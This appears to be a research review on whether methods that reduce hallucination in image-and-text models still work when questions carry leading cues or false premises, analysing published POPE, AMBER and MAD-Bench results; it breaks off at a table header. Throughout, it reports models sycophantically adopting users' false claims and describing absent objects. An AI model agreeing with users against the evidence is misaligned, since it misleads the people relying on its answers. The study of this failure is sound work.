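# Whether hallucination mitigations tuned on neutral questions still work when questions carry misleading premises

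## Neutral questions, misleading questions and the methods meant to reduce hallucination

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images as well as text (some also take video or audio) and answers in text. Such models sometimes report things that an image does not show, an error called hallucination. In object hallucination, the model says that an absent object is present. In attribute hallucination, it gives a present object a wrong property, such as colour or number. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) also lists relation hallucination, in which the model misstates how two objects are related. Researchers have proposed many methods, called mitigations, for reducing these errors, and have mostly developed and tested them on neutral questions. Whether the methods still help when a question contains a false premise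 is a separate question.

Take a photograph of a dog on a park bench, with no cat anywhere in it. A person can ask a model about the cat in at least four ways:

- "Is there a cat in the image?" This is a neutral question. It neither suggests nor presupposes an answer.
- "Is there a cat in the image? It looks like there is one." The added opinion is a leading cue.
- "What colour is the cat?" The question takes the cat for granted, which makes it a false presupposition.
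- A caption reading "A cat and a dog share a bench", followed by "Is there a cat in the image?" The caption is false accompanying text. A retrieved passage or a written description that contradicts the image would do the same job.

"Misleading question" covers every wording on this list except the neutral one. All the wordings concern the same photograph and the same fact, but they don't all need the same kind of answer. A plain "no" is enough for the question with the leading cue and for the one with the caption. Naming any colour in reply to the question about colour would be wrong, so the model has to dispute the question's premise.

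Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy in Vision-Language Models*, made "Is there a dog in the image?" a leading question by adding "It seems like there isn't". Such a cue can push a model to deny a real object, just as other cues can push it to invent one. They also asked why there were five ducks in a picture of six. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Easy is It to Fool Your Multimodal LLMs?*, report that LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, correctly said that an image contained no cat, but described one when asked what colour the cat was. They also found that strong models coped fairly easily with false information in questions beginning "Is", "Are" or "Can", so they used questions beginning "What", "How" or "Where" as a harder test. A good result on one kind of misleading question is therefore weak evidence about how a model will handle another.

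Much of this literature is classed as work on sycophancy, which means agreeing with what the user says or suggests, against the evidence. Definitions differ, and this affects which errors count as sycophantic. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) reserves the word for a model that abandons a correct output in favour of one the user seems to prefer. On that definition, a model that reports the cat under every wording is wrong but not sycophantic, because it had no correct answer to abandon. Zhao and colleagues use the word more loosely, for unwanted agreement with a statement in the query. A false caption need not express anyone's opinion, which is a reason to keep "misleading question" as the wider term.

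### How an image and a question become an answer

Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, describe the usual design. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors of numbers, an alignment network converts those vectors into a form that a language model can take in, and the language model processes them together with the words of the question. For the next word of the answer it then computes a score, called a logit, for every word in its vocabulary (strictly, for every token, which may be a piece of a word). A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

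$$p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

Here z_w is the score of word w, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The model chooses a word, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. Greedy decoding chooses the most probable word, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities.

Suppose that, for the neutral question about the cat, "no" scores 2.0 and "yes" scores 1.2, and that every other word has negligible probability. The probability of "no" is then about 0.69, and the model answers correctly. If adding "It looks like there is one" raises the score of "yes" by 1.5, the probability of "no" falls to about 0.33 and the answer becomes "yes", even though the image is the same. The final scores don't show how much came from the image and how much from the wording.

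A model can also hallucinate when the question has no misleading wording. Language models learn which objects tend to appear together, so an image of a table may make a model more likely to say "chair" whether or not there is one. Li and colleagues measured this in captions by four models on MSCOCO, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs. About half of the hallucinated objects were among the ten most frequent objects in the collection. In images with a dining table, 56 to 66 per cent of the hallucinated objects were among the ten that most often accompany dining tables. Errors in vision also contribute. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, list loss of information in the vision encoder as a suspected cause, along with errors in the training data and declining attention to the image as the answer gets longer.

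### POPE and AMBER

Work on mitigation often uses two benchmarks. One is POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which Li and colleagues built from yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" They wrote six questions for each of 500 MSCOCO images, three about objects in the image and three about absent objects. They chose the absent objects in three ways. Random sampling picks any absent object, popular sampling picks the absent objects most frequent in the whole collection, and adversarial sampling picks those that most often occur alongside the objects in the image. Each sampling method produces 3,000 questions. Many later papers use an extended version, which *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes. It adds two image collections and has 27,000 questions in total.

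Accuracy depends a good deal on which absent objects the questions ask about. InstructBLIP, the best of the five models that Li and colleagues tested, scored 88.7 per cent with random objects, 81.4 with popular ones and 74.4 with adversarial ones. MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to almost every question and so got half of them right. Its F1 score was still 66.7, because F1 on POPE combines precision (the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of present objects it confirms), and a model that always answers "yes" has perfect recall. POPE results therefore need to be read alongside the share of "yes" answers, which Li and colleagues also report.

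AMBER covers more kinds of error. Wang and colleagues collected 1,004 images and labelled the objects, their attributes and the contacts between them. In one part of the test, the model describes each image freely. The other part has about 14,200 yes-or-no questions, with 4,924 about existence, 7,628 about attributes and 1,664 about relations. The attribute questions concern state (such as colour or shape), number and action. The relation questions ask whether two objects are in direct contact.

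Wang and colleagues compute precision and recall on AMBER for the answer "no", because that is the answer a hallucinating model misses, whereas POPE computes them for "yes". This makes a large difference for mPLUG-Owl, which had an F1 of about 67 on adversarial POPE, where it said "yes" to nearly everything, and 18.9 on AMBER. AMBER's existence questions are also all about absent objects, so a mitigation that only made a model more likely to say "no" would score very well on them.

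The standard questions in both benchmarks are neutral, which Zhao and colleagues give as the reason they had to write leading versions. In POPE, "adversarial" describes how the object is chosen; the wording is the same in all three settings. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) accordingly treats the adversarial setting as a test of reliance on language priors, meaning expectations about which things usually occur together. An AMBER question such as whether the dog is black does assume there is a dog, but the annotators had confirmed that there was one.

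Neutrality is a matter of degree, because even a neutral question has to name an object, and naming it may have a little of the effect of a leading cue. On AMBER, LLaVA-1.5 wrongly answered "yes" to 24.5% of questions and wrongly answered "no" to only 3.5%. Wang and colleagues take this kind of imbalance as a sign that the content of a question easily misleads models.

Li and colleagues checked whether the wording of POPE's questions affects the result. They gave LLaVA four versions of the question, including "Can you see" and "Have you noticed", and F1 stayed between 66.7 and 68.7. This is weak evidence that wording does not matter. None of the four versions contains a false premise, and a model that always answers "yes" also scores 66.7, so LLaVA's score had very little room to change.

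### Three families of mitigation

Prompting changes the model's input text but not the model itself. An added instruction may tell the model to reason step by step, describe the image before answering, or check the question against the image. Some methods add a second round in which the model revises its first answer. Prompting requires few resources and works even on systems whose inner workings users cannot access. However, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, that prompts tend to suit only one task and that small changes in wording can shift performance considerably. Misleading questions add a further difficulty because the helpful instruction and the false cue are in the same input, and both affect the scores.

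Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on selected examples. In the simplest form, each example pairs a question with its correct answer. In preference training, each example has two answers, one faithful to the image and one hallucinated, and training makes the faithful answer more probable relative to the other. Either way, someone chooses how to word the training questions. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) is a typical example of neutral tuning. Its training set had about 160,000 question-and-answer pairs on MSCOCO images, with two "yes" and two "no" questions per image. Adding the method's training objective raised accuracy on the popular setting of POPE. Since the test questions had the same form as the training questions, this result doesn't show whether the method works on questions with leading cues or false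 presuppositions.

Decoding methods leave the prompt and the weights unchanged and alter how the model's scores are turned into words. The most relevant kind here is contrastive decoding. The model processes the normal input and a deliberately worse one, and the method subtracts the second set of scores from the first, so that words the model favours even under the worse input become less likely. The worse input may be a blurred or noisy image, so that the subtraction penalises guesses that do not depend on seeing clearly, or it may be a leading version of the question, so that the subtraction penalises the effect of the leading cue. If the two inputs differ only in the image, both contain any false cue in the question, and it is hard to predict how much of the cue's effect the subtraction will cancel.

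Beyond these families, Wang, Xu and their co-authors count direct changes to a model's internal activations as a further group of methods. Researchers have also used such changes to find where in a model the effect of a misleading prompt arises. Methods are often combined, for example by using a rewritten prompt as the second input for contrastive decoding.

### Measuring whether a gain carries over

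Testing whether a mitigation still works under misleading wording requires measuring accuracy with and without it, both on neutral questions and on misleading versions of the same questions. The neutral gain is the change in accuracy from the mitigation on the neutral questions, and the misleading gain is the change on the misleading versions. Transfer means that a gain on neutral questions persists on misleading ones.

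A further measure relates the misleading gain to the damage that the wording did in the first place. The recovered share is the part of the accuracy lost to misleading wording that the mitigation wins back:

recovered share = misleading gain ÷ (neutral accuracy − misleading accuracy, both without the mitigation)

Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of neutral questions correctly and 50 per cent of their misleading versions, so the misleading wording lowers its accuracy by 30 percentage points. The table shows three effects a mitigation might have.

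| Result | Neutral accuracy | Misleading accuracy | Neutral gain | Misleading gain | Gap that remains | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 80 | 50 | – | – | 30 | – |
| Gain on neutral questions only | 86 | 50 | 6 | 0 | 36 | 0% |
| Equal gain on both | 86 | 56 | 6 | 6 | 30 | 20% |
| Gain on misleading questions only | 80 | 74 | 0 | 24 | 6 | 80% |

The row with equal gains is the easiest to misread. Accuracy on misleading questions rises by 6 points, as much as on neutral questions, so a paper could fairly report that the method helps on misleading questions. Yet accuracy is still 30 points lower on misleading questions than on neutral ones, the same gap as before. The model has become better at the task in general but no better at resisting the false cue. The recovered share of 20 per cent does not show this without the remaining gap, because it compares the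 new accuracy on misleading questions with the old accuracy on neutral ones and so counts any general improvement as recovery.

The gap is also an imperfect measure, because it can shrink when a mitigation improves accuracy on neither kind of question. A mitigation that lowered neutral accuracy from 80 to 70 and left misleading accuracy at 50 would shrink the gap by a third. The recovered share becomes unstable when misleading wording lowers a model's accuracy by only two or three points, because the denominator is then so small that a few answers can change the result greatly. Mitigations can also cause over-rejection, in which a model disputes true premises. A model that denied every premise would score perfectly on false presuppositions, and none of the four accuracies would show this problem unless the questions also included true presuppositions.

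### Two expectations about transfer

One view is that better use of the image reduces both ordinary hallucination and sycophancy. Zhao and colleagues trace sycophancy to models relying too much on what the text makes likely and too little on what the image shows. The same description fits ordinary hallucination, such as reporting a chair beside a table when there is none. If text outweighs the image in both cases, a method that gives the image more weight should help in both, whichever questions its designers used for tuning. *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026) makes a related claim in its subtitle, that closer alignment with the early visual cortex shields models from manipulation. A counting experiment in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) lends the view some support. Its prompts overstated how many objects an image held, for example by asking for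 a description of four waterlilies where there were three. When there were few objects, the models often corrected the number. As the number of objects rose, which presumably made the right answer harder to see, they went along with the prompt more often.

The rival view is that deference to the prompt is a separate fault, which tuning on neutral questions does not correct. In *PENDULUM* (2025), two models correctly counted three soccer players in an image, but both answered two when the prompt hinted at two. Poor perception hardly explains that change. A common explanation is that training on human ratings can reward answers that match what people expect to hear, and *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* reviews evidence for this from text-only models. *Tone Matters* (2026) describes hallucination as partly an outcome of competing objectives such as helpfulness and obedience. If that is right, a model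 may detect that an image contains no cat and still give a colour when asked what colour the cat is. Zhao and colleagues emphasise visual grounding, but they also warn that the usual mitigations may not be enough because they do not address the tendency to agree.

If the image is the common remedy, accuracy should rise at least as much on misleading questions as on neutral ones, and ideally the gap between them should narrow. If deference is a separate problem, the results should resemble the row of the invented table where only neutral accuracy improves.

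Even without any mitigation, a model can be much more accurate on neutral questions than on misleading ones. In *When Prompts Override Vision*, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a plausible but absent object was in an image, and then asked about one of the object's attributes as if it were there. On one set of 3,000 images, LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly said the object was absent 54.6 per cent of the time but rejected the false premise only 6.3 per cent of the time. So for at least 48 of every 100 images, it answered the neutral question correctly but accepted the false premise. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a more recent model, scored 81.5 and 64.8 per cent, so it did the same for at least about 17 of every 100 images.

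These numbers are consistent with separate deference but do not establish it. The neutral question has a yes-or-no answer, so a model that guesses will be right half the time. The attribute question asks for a colour or a logo, and to answer correctly the model has to object without being asked to. Some of the drop may come from this change in the form of the answer. Khayatan and colleagues attribute both errors to excessive reliance on text, through learned associations in one case and the instruction in the other, and they find that the instruction has the stronger influence.

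Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, complicate the choice between the two views. They replaced images with plain black ones and put ordinary questions to nine open models. In 28.1 per cent of 9,000 pairs of model and question, the black image measurably changed the probabilities that the model computed, including those of statements that the image was blank, but the model still made up an answer. Hong and Quan call this visual sycophancy, though they stress that their test involves no pressure from a user. They argue that different remedies are needed when a model fails to detect the image, when it fails to let the image affect the answer, and when it fails at the last step, where it commits to a reply. Their test shows only that the models detected a missing image, which is much easier than detecting a single missing object, such as a cat. Still, it suggests that a model can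 fail to act on what it has detected even when the question is neutral, and a mitigation that fixed this last step might help with misleading questions without being tuned on them.

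## Step-by-step prompts and self-revision on leading versions of POPE and AMBER

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran the closest experiment to a direct test of transfer in *Towards Analyzing and Mitigating Sycophancy in Large Vision-Language Models*. They put leading questions to five models and tried three existing mitigations: chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step before answering; a detailed prompt that tells the model to check the question against the image; and Volcano, which has a model criticise and revise its own answers. They also tried their own decoding method, which did much better than the other three. The previous section drew on the same paper. Zhao and colleagues published a revised version under a new title in *Neurocomputing* in 2026, but the scores below come from the first version, posted in August 2024.

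### Turning neutral benchmarks into leading ones

Besides POPE and AMBER, Zhao and colleagues used RealworldQA (765 questions about physical scenes, some photographed from vehicles), ScienceQA (2,017 multiple-choice questions from school science) and MM-Vet (218 open questions that combine several skills). GPT-4 wrote the misleading versions. For POPE and AMBER, the researchers gave it the neutral question and the correct answer, and asked it to write a cue suggesting the opposite answer. The worked examples in the prompt ranged in tone from "I think there is" to "I'm pretty sure there isn't". The researchers then checked the results by hand and corrected some.

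Every cue in this data is therefore a false claim, either that an object in the image is absent or that an absent object is present. On POPE, a model that ignored the cues would be as accurate as it is on neutral questions, one that always agreed with them would score 0, and one that gave the same answer to every question would score 50.

In RealworldQA and ScienceQA, the cue names a wrong answer. A question about the number of pedestrians, for example, ends with "It looks like there are 5". MM-Vet has no answer options, so GPT-4 wrote "why" questions with a false presupposition for it. These questions were also graded differently. A language model gave full marks only to replies that pointed out the mistake, and its instructions included half marks for replies that said there was not enough information to judge. A drop in score on MM-Vet therefore combines the effect of the false premise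 with that of the change in task. Zhao and colleagues did not report results for the three mitigations on MM-Vet, so their comparison covers leading cues but not false presuppositions.

The five models were Qwen-VL, CogVLM2, InternVL-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and mPLUG-Owl2.1. Qwen-VL dates from 2023 and the others were available by mid-2024, so all are now several generations old. They range from about 7 billion to 34 billion parameters, and LLaVA-NeXT is the largest.

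### What the cues did without any mitigation

Leading questions lowered Qwen-VL's score on POPE's adversarial setting from 82.2 per cent to 49.0, while LLaVA-NeXT, which held up best, fell from 84.6 to 70.9. Over the three POPE settings, the five models lost between 10 and 38 percentage points. Some drops were larger on RealworldQA, where CogVLM2 fell from 63.7 to 9.2. But on ScienceQA, CogVLM2 scored 94.8 per cent on neutral questions and 95.3 on leading ones. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to special training of CogVLM2's language model, but they did not test that explanation.

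To see how the answers changed, they compared each model's reply to a neutral question with its reply to the leading version, and computed four measures:

- The consistency transformation rate (CTR) is the share of all answers that changed. Despite the name, a high value means low consistency.
- The error introduction rate (EIR) is the share of originally correct answers that became wrong.
- The error correction rate (ECR) is the share of originally wrong answers that became correct.
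- The prediction imbalance rate (PIR) is the share of changed answers that went from "yes" to "no". At 0.5, changes in the two directions balance.

| Model | Neutral accuracy | Leading accuracy | CTR | EIR | ECR | PIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 82.2 | 49.0 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.98 |
| CogVLM2 | 86.8 | 57.0 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| InternVL-1.5 | 78.8 | 59.0 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
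| LLaVA-NeXT | 84.6 | 70.9 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| mPLUG-Owl2.1 | 80.0 | 51.5 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.09 |

Every cue is false, so an answer that changes from right to wrong has moved towards the cue, and one that changes from wrong to right has moved away from it. A model that always followed the cues would have an ECR of 0. CogVLM2 comes close, at 0.03. InternVL-1.5, by contrast, corrected 45 per cent of its errors and changed 37 per cent of its correct answers to wrong ones, which looks at least as much like instability as like agreement with the cues. Zhao and colleagues suspect that its developers trained it on adversarial examples. Chance may also play a part, because the models sampled their answers, and some would have changed even if the researchers had repeated the same question. They report no repeated run of the neutral questions, so the size of this effect is unknown.

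Qwen-VL's PIR of 0.98 means that nearly all of its changed answers went from "yes" to "no". Half of the cues push the other way, so agreement alone would not produce such a lopsided pattern. Accuracy and F1 together show what happened. If A is accuracy as a fraction and half the questions concern present objects, then

$$p = \frac{F_1\,(1-A)}{1-F_1}, \qquad a = 2A - p$$

where p is the share of present objects that the model confirms and a is the share of absent objects that it denies. On neutral adversarial questions, Qwen-VL confirmed about 84 per cent of the present objects and denied 80 per cent of the absent ones. On leading questions it confirmed 6 per cent and denied 92 per cent. So when the cue asserted an absent object, Qwen-VL became better at denying it. Its overall share of "yes" answers fell from about 52 per cent to 7. Adding an opinion of either kind seems to have made the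 model say "no" to nearly everything, which is a failure, but not one that "agreeing with the user" describes well.

mPLUG-Owl2.1 did the reverse. It confirmed 91 per cent of present objects even though the cues denied them, up from 85 per cent, and it denied only 12 per cent of the absent ones, down from 75. It is a pity that Zhao and colleagues did not list the share of "yes" answers for the leading questions, as Li and colleagues did for the original ones.

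The lean may also account for another of their findings. They used a language model to score the strength of sentiment in each cue, then compared cues that changed an answer with cues that did not. The scores differed significantly for Qwen-VL, CogVLM2 and mPLUG-Owl2.1, and they conclude that a stronger tone makes these models more sycophantic. But these are the three models whose changes went mostly one way. For Qwen-VL, the cues that changed an answer were almost all denials ("there isn't"), and a sentiment classifier may well score a denial differently from an assertion. The result could therefore mostly reflect the direction of the cue rather than its strength.

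### The three mitigations

Zhao and colleagues don't give the wording of their chain-of-thought prompt, but they do print the detailed prompt, which they took from Qian and colleagues. It instructs the model to analyse the image first, then check whether the visible elements, counts and descriptive terms (such as attributes) in the question match the image, and whether the question makes sense in the scene. The model should clarify or correct anything that doesn't fit. In principle, this prompt is well suited to questions that contain a false cue.

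Lee, Park and colleagues (2023) built Volcano by fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5 to follow four steps. The model answers the question, writes feedback on its answer, revises the answer using that feedback, and then chooses between the old and new versions, which appear in random order. If it prefers the revision, it starts another round, up to a total of three. To create the training data, another model from the LLaVA family produced initial answers, and GPT-3.5 wrote feedback on them using object lists and captions, because it could not see images. Volcano learned to produce the reference answer as its revision.

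On POPE's neutral questions, the method slightly improved the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy, from 88.2 to 89.9 in the random setting, from 87.3 to 88.5 in the popular one and from 85.2 to 86.2 in the adversarial one. Lee and colleagues also tested the parts of the method separately on MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 open questions. The original LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated on 55 per cent of them, the fine-tuned model without revision on 52 per cent, and the model using the full procedure on 49 per cent. When the model accepted every revision instead of making a final choice, the rate was 56 per cent. Each difference amounts to a handful of questions, so the results only weakly suggest that training helps even without revision and that revision without the final choice can do harm.

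Zhao and colleagues don't say how they applied Volcano to models such as Qwen-VL and CogVLM2. Volcano's weights are those of a fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 and can't be transferred to another model. The researchers would have had to either train each of the five models on Volcano's data or use the prompts for each step on models that had never learned the procedure. They seem to have used only the prompts, since their overview of earlier work lists Volcano under prompt engineering and their sample replies from Qwen-VL read like those of a model without Volcano's training. One reply begins "Thank you for providing me with the feedback" and then defends the initial answer. If they did use only the prompts, the experiment tested Volcano's procedure without its training, and its results are weak evidence about the model that Lee and colleagues built.

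### Results on POPE and AMBER

The next table gives accuracy on leading questions in POPE's adversarial setting. The brackets show the percentage of present objects confirmed, then the percentage of absent objects denied. Both percentages are calculated with the formulas above from the accuracy and F1 that Zhao and colleagues report.

| Model | No mitigation | Chain of thought | Detailed prompt | Volcano |
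|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 49.0 (6 / 92) | 52.7 (7 / 99) | 49.2 (1 / 98) | 40.1 (7 / 74) |
| CogVLM2 | 57.0 (37 / 77) | 66.2 (49 / 83) | 36.1 (1 / 71) | 53.9 (55 / 53) |
| InternVL-1.5 | 59.0 (59 / 59) | 62.3 (58 / 66) | 65.9 (58 / 74) | 64.8 (59 / 71) |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 70.9 (77 / 65) | 68.4 (79 / 58) | 66.9 (70 / 64) | 65.4 (58 / 73) |
| mPLUG-Owl2.1 | 51.5 (91 / 12) | 55.1 (95 / 15) | 55.1 (47 / 63) | 44.7 (62 / 28) |

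Chain of thought helped CogVLM2 most, raising its accuracy on leading questions from 57.0 to 66.2. This recovered about 31 per cent of the accuracy lost relative to the neutral score of 86.8. The model confirmed more present objects and denied more absent ones, as the bracketed figures show. The recovered share was 17 per cent for InternVL-1.5, 13 per cent for mPLUG-Owl2.1 and 11 per cent for Qwen-VL. LLaVA-NeXT lost another 2.5 points.

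Qwen-VL's 11 per cent is a weak recovery, because the model gained accuracy by saying "no" even more often, which is correct for every absent object. With chain of thought, it still confirmed only 7 per cent of the objects that were present. mPLUG-Owl2.1's accuracy was 55.1 per cent with both chain of thought and the detailed prompt, but it said "yes" to about nine questions in ten with the first and about four in ten with the second.

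The detailed prompt helped InternVL-1.5 most, with a recovered share of 35 per cent in the adversarial setting. All of that gain came from questions about absent objects. CogVLM2 lost a further 21 points with the same prompt and confirmed almost none of the present objects. Its score of 36.1 is well below what it would get by always giving the same answer. Perhaps an instruction to look for mistakes in the question leads some models to deny whatever the question names, but that alone would not explain why CogVLM2 also denied fewer absent objects than before. Volcano raised InternVL-1.5's accuracy in all three POPE settings and lowered the accuracy of the other four models in every setting.

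Across the three settings, chain of thought raised accuracy in 10 of 15 comparisons, the detailed prompt in 7 and Volcano in 3. Some of the changes are small enough to be noise, because with 3,000 questions in each setting, a single accuracy near 50 per cent has a margin of error of nearly 2 points either way. No mitigation brought any model within 11 points of its accuracy on neutral questions.

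Chain of thought did less well on AMBER. Zhao and colleagues tested five models on its attribute and relation questions, giving ten comparisons. Chain of thought raised accuracy in only one of them, from 72.1 to 74.7 for CogVLM2 on attribute questions. The detailed prompt raised it in four, and Volcano raised it in two, both with InternVL-1.5. The attribute results for mPLUG-Owl2.1 are suspect because its accuracy (78.7) and F1 (75.4) are exactly the same with and without the leading cues, although Zhao and colleagues write that the cues severely damaged every model on AMBER. If the figures for the leading questions are a copying mistake, the apparent loss of 21 to 26 points under each of the three mitigations is a mistake too.

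### Multiple-choice and counting questions

The largest swings were on RealworldQA and ScienceQA. Zhao and colleagues did not try the mitigations on CogVLM2 for ScienceQA because the cues had not lowered its score there, so the model is missing from those rows.

| Benchmark and model | Neutral | Leading | Chain of thought | Detailed prompt | Volcano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealworldQA: Qwen-VL | 52.1 | 10.7 | 18.6 | 4.6 | 13.1 |
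| RealworldQA: CogVLM2 | 63.7 | 9.2 | 15.8 | 3.5 | 17.4 |
| RealworldQA: InternVL-1.5 | 59.1 | 40.8 | 39.6 | 39.0 | 28.1 |
| RealworldQA: LLaVA-NeXT | 56.9 | 42.2 | 43.8 | 34.9 | 39.2 |
| RealworldQA: mPLUG-Owl2.1 | 55.7 | 32.2 | 53.7 | 21.3 | 32.0 |
| ScienceQA: Qwen-VL | 60.3 | 37.9 | 41.4 | 27.6 | 31.0 |
| ScienceQA: InternVL-1.5 | 84.1 | 72.0 | 49.3 | 66.2 | 61.0 |
| ScienceQA: LLaVA-NeXT | 69.9 | 55.0 | 49.6 | 56.0 | 49.8 |
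| ScienceQA: mPLUG-Owl2.1 | 66.0 | 32.1 | 15.6 | 25.1 | 34.4 |

With chain-of-thought prompting, mPLUG-Owl2.1 recovered 92 per cent of the score it had lost on RealworldQA, far more than any of the three methods recovered in any other case. But the same prompt cut the model's ScienceQA score from 32.1 to 15.6. Both changes are far too large to be sampling noise, and Zhao and colleagues do not explain either.

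The answer format may partly explain these results. One of the ScienceQA examples has four options, so random guessing would score 25 per cent on questions like it. A score of 15.6 suggests that the model was still following the cue, or that long reasoning left the grader without a clear choice to mark. The RealworldQA example includes an instruction to answer "directly with a single word or number", which contradicts an instruction to reason first. A model that followed it would have produced no chain of thought. The detailed prompt, which also invites a long answer, lowered the score of all five models on RealworldQA.

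### How long answers become a "yes" or a "no"

Format also matters on POPE, because the benchmark accepts only "yes" or "no", while step-by-step reasoning and self-revision produce sentences. When Zhao and colleagues asked Qwen-VL with Volcano whether the sky in an image was sunny, and included a cue saying that it wasn't, the model replied at length that it could not tell. Such a reply still has to be scored, but the researchers do not describe their scoring rule for yes-or-no questions.

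Such rules can change scores by more than many mitigations do. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, scored one set of outputs from LLaVA-1.5-7B in the adversarial setting in two ways. Comparing the logits of two particular tokens for "yes" and "no" gave an F1 of 76.1. Including the forms with a capital letter or a leading space, which the model actually produces, raised it to 82.2. In five of six mitigation papers they surveyed, the reported gain in this setting was smaller than that difference. Searching the text for the words can also give misleading scores. For InstructBLIP, whose decoded replies did not begin with the answer, a search for the first "yes" or "no" gave an F1 of 66.7 in all three settings, the same as a model that always answers "yes". Reading the logits gave between 82 and 88.

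There is no evidence that Zhao and colleagues made either mistake. But if their scoring rule counted every reply without a clear "yes" as a "no", it would account for some of Qwen-VL's lean towards "no". A mitigation that made replies longer or more hesitant could then lower measured accuracy even when the model had judged the image correctly.

### Why extra steps might not remove the cue

All three methods leave the leading cue in the input. In Volcano, the prompts for feedback, revision and the final choice all repeat the original question, so the cue appears in four prompts over one round and ten over three. If the cue caused an error in the first answer, it can cause the same error in the feedback.

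Errors can also carry over from a chain of thought into the answer. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026), the rate of hallucination in a model's reasoning correlated very closely with the rate in its answers (above 0.96). The paper attributes this to attention carrying invented content from the reasoning into the answer. *Talked Out of the Truth* provides more direct evidence on misleading questions. It tested five recent reasoning models on questions that each model had answered correctly without pressure. When the user asserted a wrong answer, the models adopted it 58 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 31 per cent for Gemini-3-Flash-Preview to 79 per cent for GPT-5.4-Mini. In a further test on mathematical questions with figures, the researchers replaced the reasoning a model had produced under pressure with its own earlier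 reasoning and let it answer again. This restored the right answer in 79.2 per cent of the cases where the model had adopted the wrong one. The result shows that a false claim can enter the reasoning and pass from there into the answer. It does not show whether the models would have done better or worse without reasoning, since all five reasoned throughout.

### The missing neutral scores

Zhao and colleagues report only three of the four accuracies needed to test transfer for chain of thought, the detailed prompt and Volcano. The missing one is the mitigated models' accuracy on neutral questions, which they did measure for their own decoding method.

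Volcano lowered Qwen-VL's accuracy on leading questions from 49.0 to 40.1, and the published scores fit two explanations. The procedure may have been able to raise Qwen-VL's accuracy on neutral questions by a point, as it did for LLaVA-1.5, in which case the misleading cue turned a small gain into a large loss and the mitigation failed to transfer. Or Qwen-VL may be unable to revise its answers sensibly without being trained to do so, in which case it would have lost 9 points on neutral questions too and there was no gain to transfer.

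For chain of thought, the second explanation is quite plausible. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) compares eight multimodal reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were trained from. On five benchmarks, most of them about perception, the reasoning models hallucinated more, at both 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. This evidence is indirect, because the models were trained to reason rather than prompted to, and POPE was not among the benchmarks. Still, it makes it unsafe to assume that step-by-step reasoning improves answers to neutral questions about what an image contains. The successes are also hard to interpret without results on neutral questions. CogVLM2's 9.2-point gain with chain of thought could be a general improvement that would also appear on neutral questions, or a specific resistance to the misleading cue.

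The known gains on neutral questions were also too small to offset most of the loss from leading cues, even if they had carried over in full. Volcano raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on neutral POPE by 1.0 to 1.7 points, while leading cues lowered the five models' scores in the adversarial setting by an average of 25 points.

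## A prompt that tells the model to check the question first

Zhao and colleagues took their detailed prompt from Qian and colleagues at Apple, who wrote it in 2024 for MAD-Bench, a set of 1,000 image-question pairs in which each question contains a false presupposition. The prompt raised one open model's accuracy on MAD-Bench from 18.7 to 82.3 per cent. On the leading versions of POPE, the same prompt raised accuracy in only 7 of 15 comparisons.

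### What MAD-Bench contains

Most of the benchmark's questions, 778 in all, ask about absent objects, such as the fruit on a pizza that has none. Another 115 misdescribe the scene, 51 misstate text or the thing it is printed on, and 32 overstate the number of objects. The remaining 24 give an object the wrong attribute, such as one that asks about the texture of a yellow scarf when the scarf is pink. The overall score therefore mainly measures object hallucination. It shows very little about attributes, because there are so few attribute questions that a single answer changes that category's score by more than 4 percentage points.

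GPT-4o wrote the questions, and the researchers filtered them by hand. They told GPT-4o to keep most of each question consistent with the image and to avoid openings such as "is", "are" and "can". Models resist false claims more easily in questions that start this way, as LLaVA-1.5 did when asked directly about the absent cat. Qian and colleagues also suspected that the models' training data already included false "Is/Are/Can" questions, which would make such questions too easy a test.

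GPT-4o also marked each reply as misled or not, and agreed with human graders on 98 per cent of a sample of 500. Its prompt identifies the question as misleading and describes the kind of error. The prompt has a place for the question and the reply but none for the image, so GPT-4o could apparently check whether a reply disputed the premise but not whether the correction was right. In the counting category, any number smaller than the one in the question would pass.

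Without the added prompt, the 19 models scored between about 4 per cent and 82.8 per cent, with GPT-4V the highest. (The paper's abstract lists 82.8 as GPT-4o's score, but GPT-4o scored 82.4 in the full results.) Qwen-VL-Chat was the best open model at 74.2 per cent, and no other open model scored much above 50.

### Scores with the added paragraph

The prompt is a long paragraph, written with GPT-4's help, that usually goes before the question. It tells the model to think step by step, analyse the image, and then compare it with the question. Four of its checks, on visible elements, quantities, descriptive terms and setting, closely match four of the benchmark's five categories. It ends by telling the model to clarify or correct any inconsistency. Qian and colleagues tested it on five models, and the table gives their percentage accuracy without and with the prompt.

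| Model | All questions | Absent objects | Scene | Text | Attributes | Counting |
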